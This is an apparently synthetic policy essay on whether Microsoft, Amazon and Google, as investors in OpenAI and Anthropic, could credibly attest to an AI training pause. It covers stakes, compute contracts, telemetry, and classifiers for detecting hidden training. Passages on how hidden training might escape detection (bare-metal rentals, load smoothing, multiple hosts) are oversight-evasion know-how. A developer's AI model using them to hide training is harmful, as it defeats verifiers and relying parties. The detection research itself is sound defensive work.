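# Cloud providers as verifiers of an AI training pause when they also invest in the developer

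## Why a cloud provider might be asked to confirm a training pause

A training pause is a declared halt in the training of more capable AI models, lasting for a stated period or until a stated condition holds. Only the few frontier developers that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, could declare a pause that matters. Outsiders cannot enter the data centers where the training happens, so the companies that run them are an obvious source of confirmation that a developer is keeping its promise. Frontier developers often rent their computing from a cloud provider, a company that owns or operates data centers and rents the machines to others. The provider meters use to bill for it, so it ought to notice if a customer continues a very large job it has promised to stop.

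Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the three largest cloud providers for this purpose, would have a conflict of interest in confirming a pause because they hold stakes in the developers they host, earn large revenues from them and build competing models. An investor-provider is a cloud provider that holds shares, or rights to shares, in a developer it hosts.

### Who promises, who looks, who relies

An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train a model, the developer runs data or tasks through it, measures how far the output falls short, adjusts the weights and repeats, for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, without changing the weights. A developer that pauses training still has customers to serve, so its rented chips stay busy with inference. An observer who could see only that the chips were running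 could not tell whether training had stopped.

Training also comes in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A developer can halt pretraining and continue reinforcement learning, so anyone asked to confirm a pause needs to know which stage the promise covers.

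The confirmation would be an attestation, a signed statement that a stated fact held over a stated period, made for others to rely on. For example, a provider might attest that no training run above a certain size took place for a customer in its data centers between December 1 and January 15. Those who act on the attestation are called relying parties. They could include a rival developer that holds back its next model, a regulator that decides not to investigate, or a foreign government that tells its companies to wait.

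The developer promises to pause training, the cloud provider observes the machines, and a relying party acts on the provider's statement without seeing them. The relying party has only the statement and its opinion of the provider to go on. If the statement is false, much of the loss falls on the relying party, and a rival developer that did pause stands to lose the most.

### What a developer's own word is worth

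A cloud provider's confirmation of a pause is needed only if the developer's own statement isn't enough. Anthropic's record in 2026 is a useful test of whether a developer's statement is enough, because the company has written about pausing often and at length.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for developing AI, had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and loosened that commitment. It did so openly and may have had good reasons. But a developer can change a commitment it made on its own, and a rival that had planned around the old version would have had no say.

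By June the company was describing a different kind of pause, one that depended on others. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a single lab could pause at once but would accomplish little, since it would mainly change who was in front. If systems existed to check that others had stopped, they expected that Anthropic would "slow down or temporarily pause" alongside other developers at or near the frontier. Such systems are hard to build, they wrote, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", the inputs are general-purpose, and whoever continues in secret while the others wait could inherit the lead. Even detecting a breach, which they treat as a lower standard than verifying compliance, is harder for AI than for other technologies. A credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.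 The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported that none of this was in place.

That reasoning applies to Anthropic as much as to its competitors. If the incentive to secretly break a pause is as large as Favaro and Clark say, no rival should take Anthropic's announcement of a pause on trust, whatever that rival thinks of the people making it.

In July, employees across the industry made a similar point in a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks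 the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* counted 1,273 signatories, including employees of Microsoft and Amazon. These employees signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit either company to anything.

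In September, Amodei (2026) moved the discussion from pausing to pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slowing the rate at which models improve, and added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". To check this, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company with employee-like access. The same month, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to agree a pacing framework "independently verifiable by third parties", but did not specify who those third parties would be. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

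In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security around its weights. These positions are compatible with the June statement, whose condition nobody has met. Still, "undesirable" is stronger than anything in that statement, and a rival trying to predict Anthropic's conduct from its publications would have had to revise its forecast several times in ten months.

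Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next frontier model is the nearest thing to a real case, but it is a narrow one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) uses the word "paused" in its title, but in the paragraph it quotes, Amodei writes only that Anthropic "delayed" the work. The delay covers the pretraining of one model, and the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic will decide for itself whether safety has improved enough to resume in January.

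Investors still acted on the announcement, though they had no way to check what was happening inside the data centers. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% that day, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. The delay may not explain the whole rise, since the essay also covered other subjects and share prices move for many reasons.

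Another proposal from the same weeks has a similar gap, because it relies on figures from the developers it would restrain. Pachocki suggested that laboratories individually adopt common limits, set partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly pretrained model predicts text. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on December 4 and published his own company's loss curve in reply, which is more than laboratories usually share.

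### Where the provider comes in

The idea that a cloud provider could fill this gap comes mainly from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024). Governments overseeing frontier AI depend heavily on what companies tell them. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that this information may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. It proposes putting the cloud provider, which it calls the "compute provider", between developer and regulator. Other industries already work this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some away at the gate, and banks keep records and act to stop illicit transfers.

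Heim and colleagues gave the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects the developer's weights and other secrets from theft. As a record keeper, it collects and retains high-level information about who used how much computing. As a verifier, it checks whether the customer's activity matches what the customer has declared. In some cases it also acts as an enforcer, by limiting or cutting off a customer that breaks the rules. Confirming a pause would draw mainly on record keeping and verification. They treat verification and enforcement as separate roles, so a provider could attest to a breach without cutting off the customer.

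Several things made cloud providers attractive for the job. A regulator would have only a few firms to deal with, since there are far fewer providers than banks and each typically serves several AI companies. Providers already hold much of the relevant information because they track use for billing and for managing their machines. They control the hardware, so they can deny service to a customer directly. Heim and colleagues also thought that providers could do much of this without reading customers' code or data.

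In one of their illustrations, a developer tells its cloud provider that it used its computing to train several small models rather than one large model that would fall under stricter rules. The provider compares this claim with actual usage and flags any mismatch for investigation. A training pause would need roughly the same check, except that the developer would claim to have run only inference.

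Heim and colleagues' proposal is an imperfect fit for a training pause, though, because it concerns legal duties. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In their design, a regulator backs the provider and can demand information and investigate violations. A voluntary pause may have no such regulator, and the party relying on the provider's confirmation may be a competitor with no power to demand anything. A single provider can also monitor only its own machines. Heim and colleagues recognized that a developer might split its work among several providers, and they called for standardized reporting across all of them.

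Heim and colleagues also noted the ownership problem in 2024, pointing to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and granted that such ties complicate oversight. They wanted the rules to cover providers closely linked to a developer, as well as companies that supply their own computing, so that nobody could escape by labelling a training run as internal use. But covering a linked provider does not by itself make its reports reliable. Heim and colleagues distrusted developers' self-reports because developers have an incentive to obscure information, and a provider that owns part of the developer seems to have the same incentive.

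### What the providers have put their names to

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have taken different public positions on outside checks. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long and sets no penalties or timeline, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the audits are to be external as well as internal, and that the signatories include Google, Meta,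 OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch where the executives agreed on the text.

The two missing signatures are weak evidence of how those companies view verification. The reported terms concern the controls that laboratories place on their own frontier models, and a company might decline to sign for unrelated reasons. Parekh reports that Nadella was among the executives who backed Amodei's September essay within hours. Google agreed to audits of itself by signing, but the reported terms do not oblige it to tell anyone what Anthropic or another customer is running in its data centers.

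ABC News named no outside body that had confirmed Anthropic's delay. Neither its report nor the paragraph in which Amodei announced the delay mentions Amazon, Google or any other provider as a witness. This is weak evidence about what providers have been willing to do, because one of them may have privately offered or refused a statement, or agreed to something in an unpublished contract.

An attestation from a provider could be doubted for two reasons. The provider may not have enough information to tell a forbidden training run from permitted inference on its own machines without opening the customer's files, though Heim and colleagues were fairly hopeful that it would for the largest jobs. It might also choose not to report a breach, since a truthful report could damage a company it has invested in and earns money from, and might break a contract. Better instruments would help with the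 first problem but do very little about the second.

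## What Microsoft, Amazon and Google own, earn and host

When a cloud provider has invested in a developer, how much it could lose by reporting a breach depends on the size of its stake and what it earns from the developer. Outsiders can now estimate both fairly well for Anthropic, because its stock market listing required it to publish the terms of its largest supply contracts. OpenAI has made no such filing, so most of what outsiders know about its arrangements comes from the companies it pays.

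### Microsoft and OpenAI

At the end of 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of Microsoft's quarterly report. The percentage is "as-converted", meaning it counts instruments Microsoft could exchange for shares as if it had already exchanged them. Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of the $13 billion in funding it had promised OpenAI. If OpenAI has issued shares to other investors since then, Microsoft's percentage is now lower.

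OpenAI is also a very large customer of Microsoft's. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). The revenue includes a share of OpenAI's own sales, so only part of it is rent for computers.

*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports, based on Microsoft's quarterly filing, that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue between July and September 2026. That was about 11% of the quarter's total, which Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results put at $92.3 billion. It was also two-thirds more than the average quarter of the year before, and more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI added $207 million to its net income that quarter,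 after reducing it by $3.1 billion in the same quarter of 2025.

The dependence is heavier within Microsoft's AI business. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. This is an outside estimate and rougher than the 11%.

Much of OpenAI's spending with Microsoft is still to come. When the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. That figure comes from AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), which draws on a running ledger of such deals. OpenAI and its suppliers have not disclosed the cancellation terms for most of their contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $250 billion OpenAI would owe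 if it needed less computing.

Microsoft also competes with OpenAI. It trains its own models under the name MAI and sells AI products to many of the businesses that OpenAI wants as customers.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google and Microsoft were among seven companies that bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale alongside the offering.

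Amazon was set to own 14.6% of Anthropic after the IPO and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) used a preliminary version. The final stakes were smaller partly because Anthropic sold more shares to the public than it had first planned, which diluted both holders. It also sold its shares at $83 instead of the $74 it had assumed, so Google's $10 billion purchase bought fewer of them. Amazon had invested roughly $18 billion for shares worth about $161 billion at the offering price, and Google had invested roughly $33 billion for shares worth about $147 billion.

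Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says these have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no vote, except where the law requires one, and that the holders are "primarily strategic business partners". A company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote to start or end a pause, but they gain and lose with Anthropic's share price like any other shareholder.

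Amazon's 14.6% stake appears to exceed the 12% ownership cap in its agreement with Anthropic. Amazon made part of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Lichtenberg reports that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12%, and that Amazon chose not to waive the cap for the listing. He does not explain how the companies measure the 12%. They probably use a wider count of shares than the prospectus does, including shares Anthropic has yet to issue to employees and noteholders. The reported valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares at $83 each, of which Amazon's 1.94 billion would be under 11%.

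Converting all of Amazon's remaining notes would raise its ownership of Anthropic to 23.6%. The additional shares were worth about $128 billion at the offering price. Amazon already values the notes much as if they were shares. It carried them at $146.2 billion on September 30, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), although it had lent only a few billion dollars. So 23.6% is probably the better measure of Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic.

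Google's cap is 14.99%, and its shares are below that. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in March and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request through 2030. Anthropic can draw that money only if it meets conditions in certain computing contracts and hits targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. If it misses a revenue target, Google can defer the funding tied to that target. Google's $10 billion purchase in the private sale counted toward the $20 billion, so $10 billion remains. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the conditional part was $30 billion, and the published accounts don't explain the difference.

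Amazon has also promised Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for the computing capacity it takes up. Anthropic blacked out Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity milestones in the contracts it filed, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a long pause would make Anthropic miss a target or milestone.

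Anthropic has also committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft for capacity whether or not it uses it, under take-or-pay contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists minimums of $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by the middle of 2033. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing, and Anthropic raised it in an amendment a week later.

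Anthropic can end any of these contracts if the provider seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. It cannot end a contract on the ground that a pause has reduced its use of computing. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments.

The three providers also sell Anthropic's Claude models. Many customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and the provider keeps a fee. In 2023 such sales brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue, but between January and September 2026 their share was about 44%. Google sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses, and Amazon sells its Nova models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and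 that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into these deals when she chaired the agency, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

Ownership and revenue matter to different degrees for each provider. Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year over the contract, which Cape Fear Advisors put at 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. Amazon's whole position in Anthropic was worth $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twenty times as much. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. So Amazon's interest in Anthropic is mostly that of a shareholder, and Google's probably is too, while Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI as a customer.

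### Providers with ties to both developers

Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. It committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025 and bought more shares in November's private sale. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the quarter to June. Its holding in Anthropic is less well documented than Amazon's or Google's, and press accounts of the listing do not state the percentage.

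Amazon also hosts both OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts between Amazon and the two developers. Anthropic accounts for $110 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. The ledger covers only supply contracts, so it does not show whether Amazon also owns part of OpenAI.

| Provider and developer | Ownership | Purchase commitment to the provider | Size per year | Provider's own models |
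|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% (end of 2025) | $250 billion | $24.1 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 | MAI |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Shares, percentage unclear | At least $44.9 billion | $6.7 billion on average | MAI |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% if all notes convert | At least $110.0 billion | $11.0 billion on average | Nova |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Unclear | About $138 billion, by subtraction | Unclear | Nova |
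| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion | $16.5 billion on average | Gemini |

The yearly averages are Sean's arithmetic and assume even spending, which is unlikely in practice because new capacity arrives in stages.

A provider that hosts two rivals has one advantage as a verifier. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pause together, Microsoft could monitor part of each company's computing with the same instruments and the same definition of training. But it would be reporting to one company it partly owns on the conduct of another. Both companies would know that Microsoft earns far more from OpenAI than from Anthropic, and Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether Microsoft would examine OpenAI, its biggest customer, as closely.

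### When the provider and the developer are one company

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, belongs to Google and trains its models on chips in Google's own data centers. If it declared a pause and Google confirmed it, Google would be verifying its own promise. There would be no customer contract between the two, and no outside customer's bill would depend on the metered usage. Even if Google had excellent records of what its chips were doing, a rival reading its statement would have only the developer's word.

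Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a reason not to report a violation of the pause, but the two companies have different managers, different boards and a contract that each could enforce against the other. Amazon's managers could decide that protecting Amazon mattered more than protecting Anthropic's share price. Google's managers could not make the same choice about Google DeepMind, because it is part of Google.

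The same is true of any provider's in-house models, including MAI and Nova, though those matter less to a pause as long as they are behind the frontier. SpaceX, which rents supercomputers to Anthropic, also builds models that compete with Claude, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted. A pause that covered all the frontier developers would therefore need at least two kinds of arrangement. Outside hosts could provide some information about Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google DeepMind would need a checker from outside Google.

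During a joint pause, Google would be vouching for Anthropic's compliance while its own laboratory was also supposed to pause. Google's investment in Anthropic would give it a reason to overlook a breach, but it would also have a reason to report one because the two companies compete. Outsiders could not easily tell which reason was stronger.

### How much of a developer's computing the providers host

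The value of a provider's statement depends on how much of the developer's computing runs on the provider's machines. No public source gives that amount as a share of chips, so spending commitments are the nearest substitute.

Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of its total computing commitments of $895.4 billion, including leases. Google accounts for less than 14% of the total, Amazon for about 12% and Microsoft for 5%. Anthropic gave the total in the November amendment to its S-1, as *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported. The original filing left the total blank. In October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put it at roughly $800 billion, which would make the three clouds' share about 35%.

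Google's true share may be higher. Anthropic has also agreed to buy computing on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of commitments, and Google is only one of the suppliers. If none of this spending is already counted in the $895.4 billion, and Google supplied all of the computing for the full $150 billion, the three clouds would have about 41% of the combined total and Google about 26%.

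A proposal for verification by cloud providers could easily overlook some of the largest suppliers outside Microsoft, Amazon and Google. SpaceX's subsidiary SpaceXAI has agreements with Anthropic worth up to $120.5 billion, about as much as Google's minimum. Broadcom leases chip equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to take up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. A company that leases out equipment does not necessarily operate it, so Broadcom may not have the usage records that a cloud provider would. Akamai, better known for delivering web traffic, has a contract worth about $11.6 billion.

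Akamai's contract also shows how hard it is to draw up a complete list of hosts. Akamai disclosed the deal in its own filings, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with the 2026 filings of Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts and counted eighteen relationships. The two sides named each other in only four of them. Alphabet refers to a $20 billion commitment to "a private company", which Cape Fear Advisors takes to be Anthropic. A relying party that wanted statements from every host would have to ask Anthropic who they were, and would have no public record to check the answer against.

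Spending is only a rough measure of computing, partly because prices vary with the length of the contract. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its computing and infrastructure bill, and told investors that this costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. If the short-term price were double the multi-year price, that half of the bill would have bought only a third of the computing. The contracts also buy different chips, and some of the money may go on storage and networking.

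The totals also mix different kinds of promise, since the three clouds' figures are minimums and SpaceXAI's is a maximum. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that either depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or include a right to terminate, so some of that capacity may never exist.

Timing makes the largest difference. Amazon's contract runs for ten years and Google's for more than seven, but a pause might last only weeks or months, so the relevant providers are those supplying computers during that time. Payments to SpaceXAI rise to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is in place, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the combined minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which average $34 billion a year. So if Anthropic had asked its three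 investor-providers to confirm its current delay in pretraining, the statement might have left out its largest supplier by monthly payments. This could also change quickly, because either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice, one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March.

Spending also doesn't show which supplier hosts the training. A developer could serve its customers from nine suppliers' machines and train its next model on a tenth's. Only the tenth supplier's statement would then matter, however small its share of the budget.

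OpenAI's position is harder to measure because it publishes less. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts at face value, including amounts that are upper limits. Oracle has about $300 billion (41%) through the Stargate data center projects, Microsoft has $250 billion (34%), and Amazon has $138 billion (19%) if the subtraction is right, which leaves about $42 billion for everyone else. If Google hosts any of OpenAI's computing, its contract is either part of that remainder or missing from the count.

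OpenAI's past spending looks more concentrated than its future commitments. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, examined annual accounts in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. Some of that money was probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales rather than payment for computing, but Microsoft could probably still see a larger part of OpenAI's computing than its 34% share of future commitments suggests. It will see a smaller part if Oracle and Amazon deliver what they have promised.

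No single provider can attest that Anthropic or OpenAI has halted training across the whole company. Google, for example, could truthfully state only that Anthropic carried out no training run above a certain size on Google's machines between two dates. That statement would still be true if Anthropic trained at SpaceXAI instead. Adding statements from Amazon and Microsoft would not be enough, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have large suppliers outside these three providers. Anyone relying on the statements would need matching ones from every host, covering the same dates and using the same definition of training, and some way to know that the list of hosts was complete.

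## What a provider can observe about a customer's computing

Besides its contracts and bills, a cloud provider has telemetry, which consists of automatic measurements such as chip use, power draw and network traffic. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such measurements and use them to understand what customers are running. Providers keep all these records for purposes other than checking a pause, and the records that are hardest for a customer to falsify give the least specific information about training.

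### The records a provider keeps

Contracts and bills are the hardest records to dispute. They identify the customer, the type and number of machines it rented, and the dates. Heim and colleagues judge this information highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. It shows the most computing the customer could have done on those machines, so a company that rented 500 chips for a month can't have pretrained a frontier model on them. This is less useful for OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent enough machines to pretrain one. Under a take-or-pay contract, which charges the customer whether or not it uses the machines, the bill may not change when training stops.

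The provider also knows which machines it assigned to the customer, for how many hours, and how they are connected. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network make large-scale training much more likely, while machines that cannot exchange data cannot easily share a job. Readings of how busy each chip was provide further evidence. A large cluster that sat idle for the whole pause was almost certainly not used for training, but a developer with paying customers would probably run inference on it rather than leave it idle.

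Power draw can help a provider distinguish training from inference. When many chips train one model, they calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. Inference has no shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for the training rhythm and tested it on simulated power readings from a data center. With at least two readings a second and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it found at least 96% of training runs when the operator was not trying to hide them. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so a provider's ordinary logs may not record power often enough to detect training reliably.

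A rhythm in the power draw does not prove that training took place. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of offline inference can produce one, and so can fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on a finished model, which a pause might permit. Equipment that smooths a data center's load to help the electricity grid can also erase the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated readings because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. Microsoft, Amazon and Google presumably have such measurements for their own buildings, so they could test how well the method works in practice.

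Traffic between chips gives another clue. Chips that train a model together exchange results in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has divided the work among them. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to combine these patterns with fairly constant chip use and little internet traffic. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job, even if the provider can't tell what the job is. Large models also run across several chips during inference, though, so traffic between chips is not enough to distinguish training from inference. Internet traffic helps distinguish them, because serving customers produces a constant flow of requests and answers. It helps less when the developer's own staff or software use the model.

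Storage is the weakest evidence. A training run reads a lot of data and regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can restart after a failure. A provider that noticed very large files appearing at regular intervals would have a reason to ask about them. But backups, logs and copies of finished models also take up space, and customers can encrypt whatever they store. The absence of such files would prove little, since the developer might keep its checkpoints with another company.

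### What the provider normally cannot see

A provider does not normally see the customer's code, data or weights. Heim and colleagues explain that this is by design, and that providers look at customer data only with permission, when they must do so to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. Without that access, a provider cannot directly check which model a job involves or whether its weights changed.

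A provider cannot see the purpose of a job. This makes a pause harder to verify, because a pause forbids training *more capable* models but may permit other training. A job that produces a cheaper version of an existing model could generate much the same telemetry as one that produces a better model. The provider could report the size of both jobs, but it would have to ask the developer what they were for.

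How much telemetry a provider can trust depends on how it rents out its machines. Usually the provider runs the hypervisor, the software that divides each machine among customers, and can read the chips' counters from there. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. Some customers instead rent whole machines, often called bare metal, and install their own operating system, so the chip readings pass through software the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari treat an operator who controls all the software as a harder case, in which the readings are reliable only if the hardware prevents tampering.

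With a bare-metal customer, the provider can still use equipment outside the machine, such as power meters, and it still knows the hours used. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests also taking the measurements for classification at network switches, which the provider runs. When a hypervisor divides chips among virtual machines, it hides low-level telemetry and makes it harder to attribute computing to a customer, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). That probably matters less for a frontier developer, which tends to fill whole machines.

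Hardware encryption can hide the contents of a customer's job from the provider. Many recent processors, including NVIDIA's H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which code and data stay unreadable even to the company that owns the machine. The provider could still measure the job's hours, power draw and volume of traffic. The same hardware might one day let a customer prove a chosen fact about a job without revealing the rest. That check would not depend on the provider's records.

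### Classifying a job without opening it

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry whether a job is training, inference or something else. Heim and colleagues describe a procedure in which the provider first lists the hardware it offers that could train a frontier model within a reasonable time and budget. Providers tend to specialize in particular configurations, so the list could be short.

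For each configuration, the provider then collects labeled examples, which are telemetry from jobs it already knows to be training or inference. Investor-providers have an advantage here because Microsoft, Amazon and Google all train their own models and can record telemetry from those jobs. The provider uses the examples to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new jobs into the same categories, and then tests the result.

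When a customer asks for hardware on the list, the provider confirms who the customer is and asks it to declare what it will run. During a pause, the customer might declare "inference only", or inference plus training jobs below a stated size. The provider runs the classifier on the customer's jobs, compares the results with the declaration, and follows up on doubtful cases, for instance by asking the customer to explain them.

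Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and whoever uses it chooses how high that probability must be to flag the job. Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator would set a low threshold and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would probably set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. Two honest providers could therefore reach different findings from the same telemetry. An attestation that relies on a classifier should state the threshold, and the provider should commit to that threshold before the pause begins.

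### How accurate the classifiers are

Early results were encouraging but came from easy conditions. In 2022, researchers using records of more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT computing cluster distinguished between AI jobs of different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

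Three experiments from 2026 did better, and they tested the distinction a pause depends on, between training and other computing. Rahman and Tajdari used nine standard readings that NVIDIA chips report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran 162 different jobs on nine models of chip, for a total of 1,404 runs. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of the training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others.

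In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, so their readings did not depend on the chip's software. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognize during weight updates, which do not occur in inference.

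*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that was trained only on the declared work, inference and idle time, and treats anything else as suspicious. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating text, as declared. Run continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

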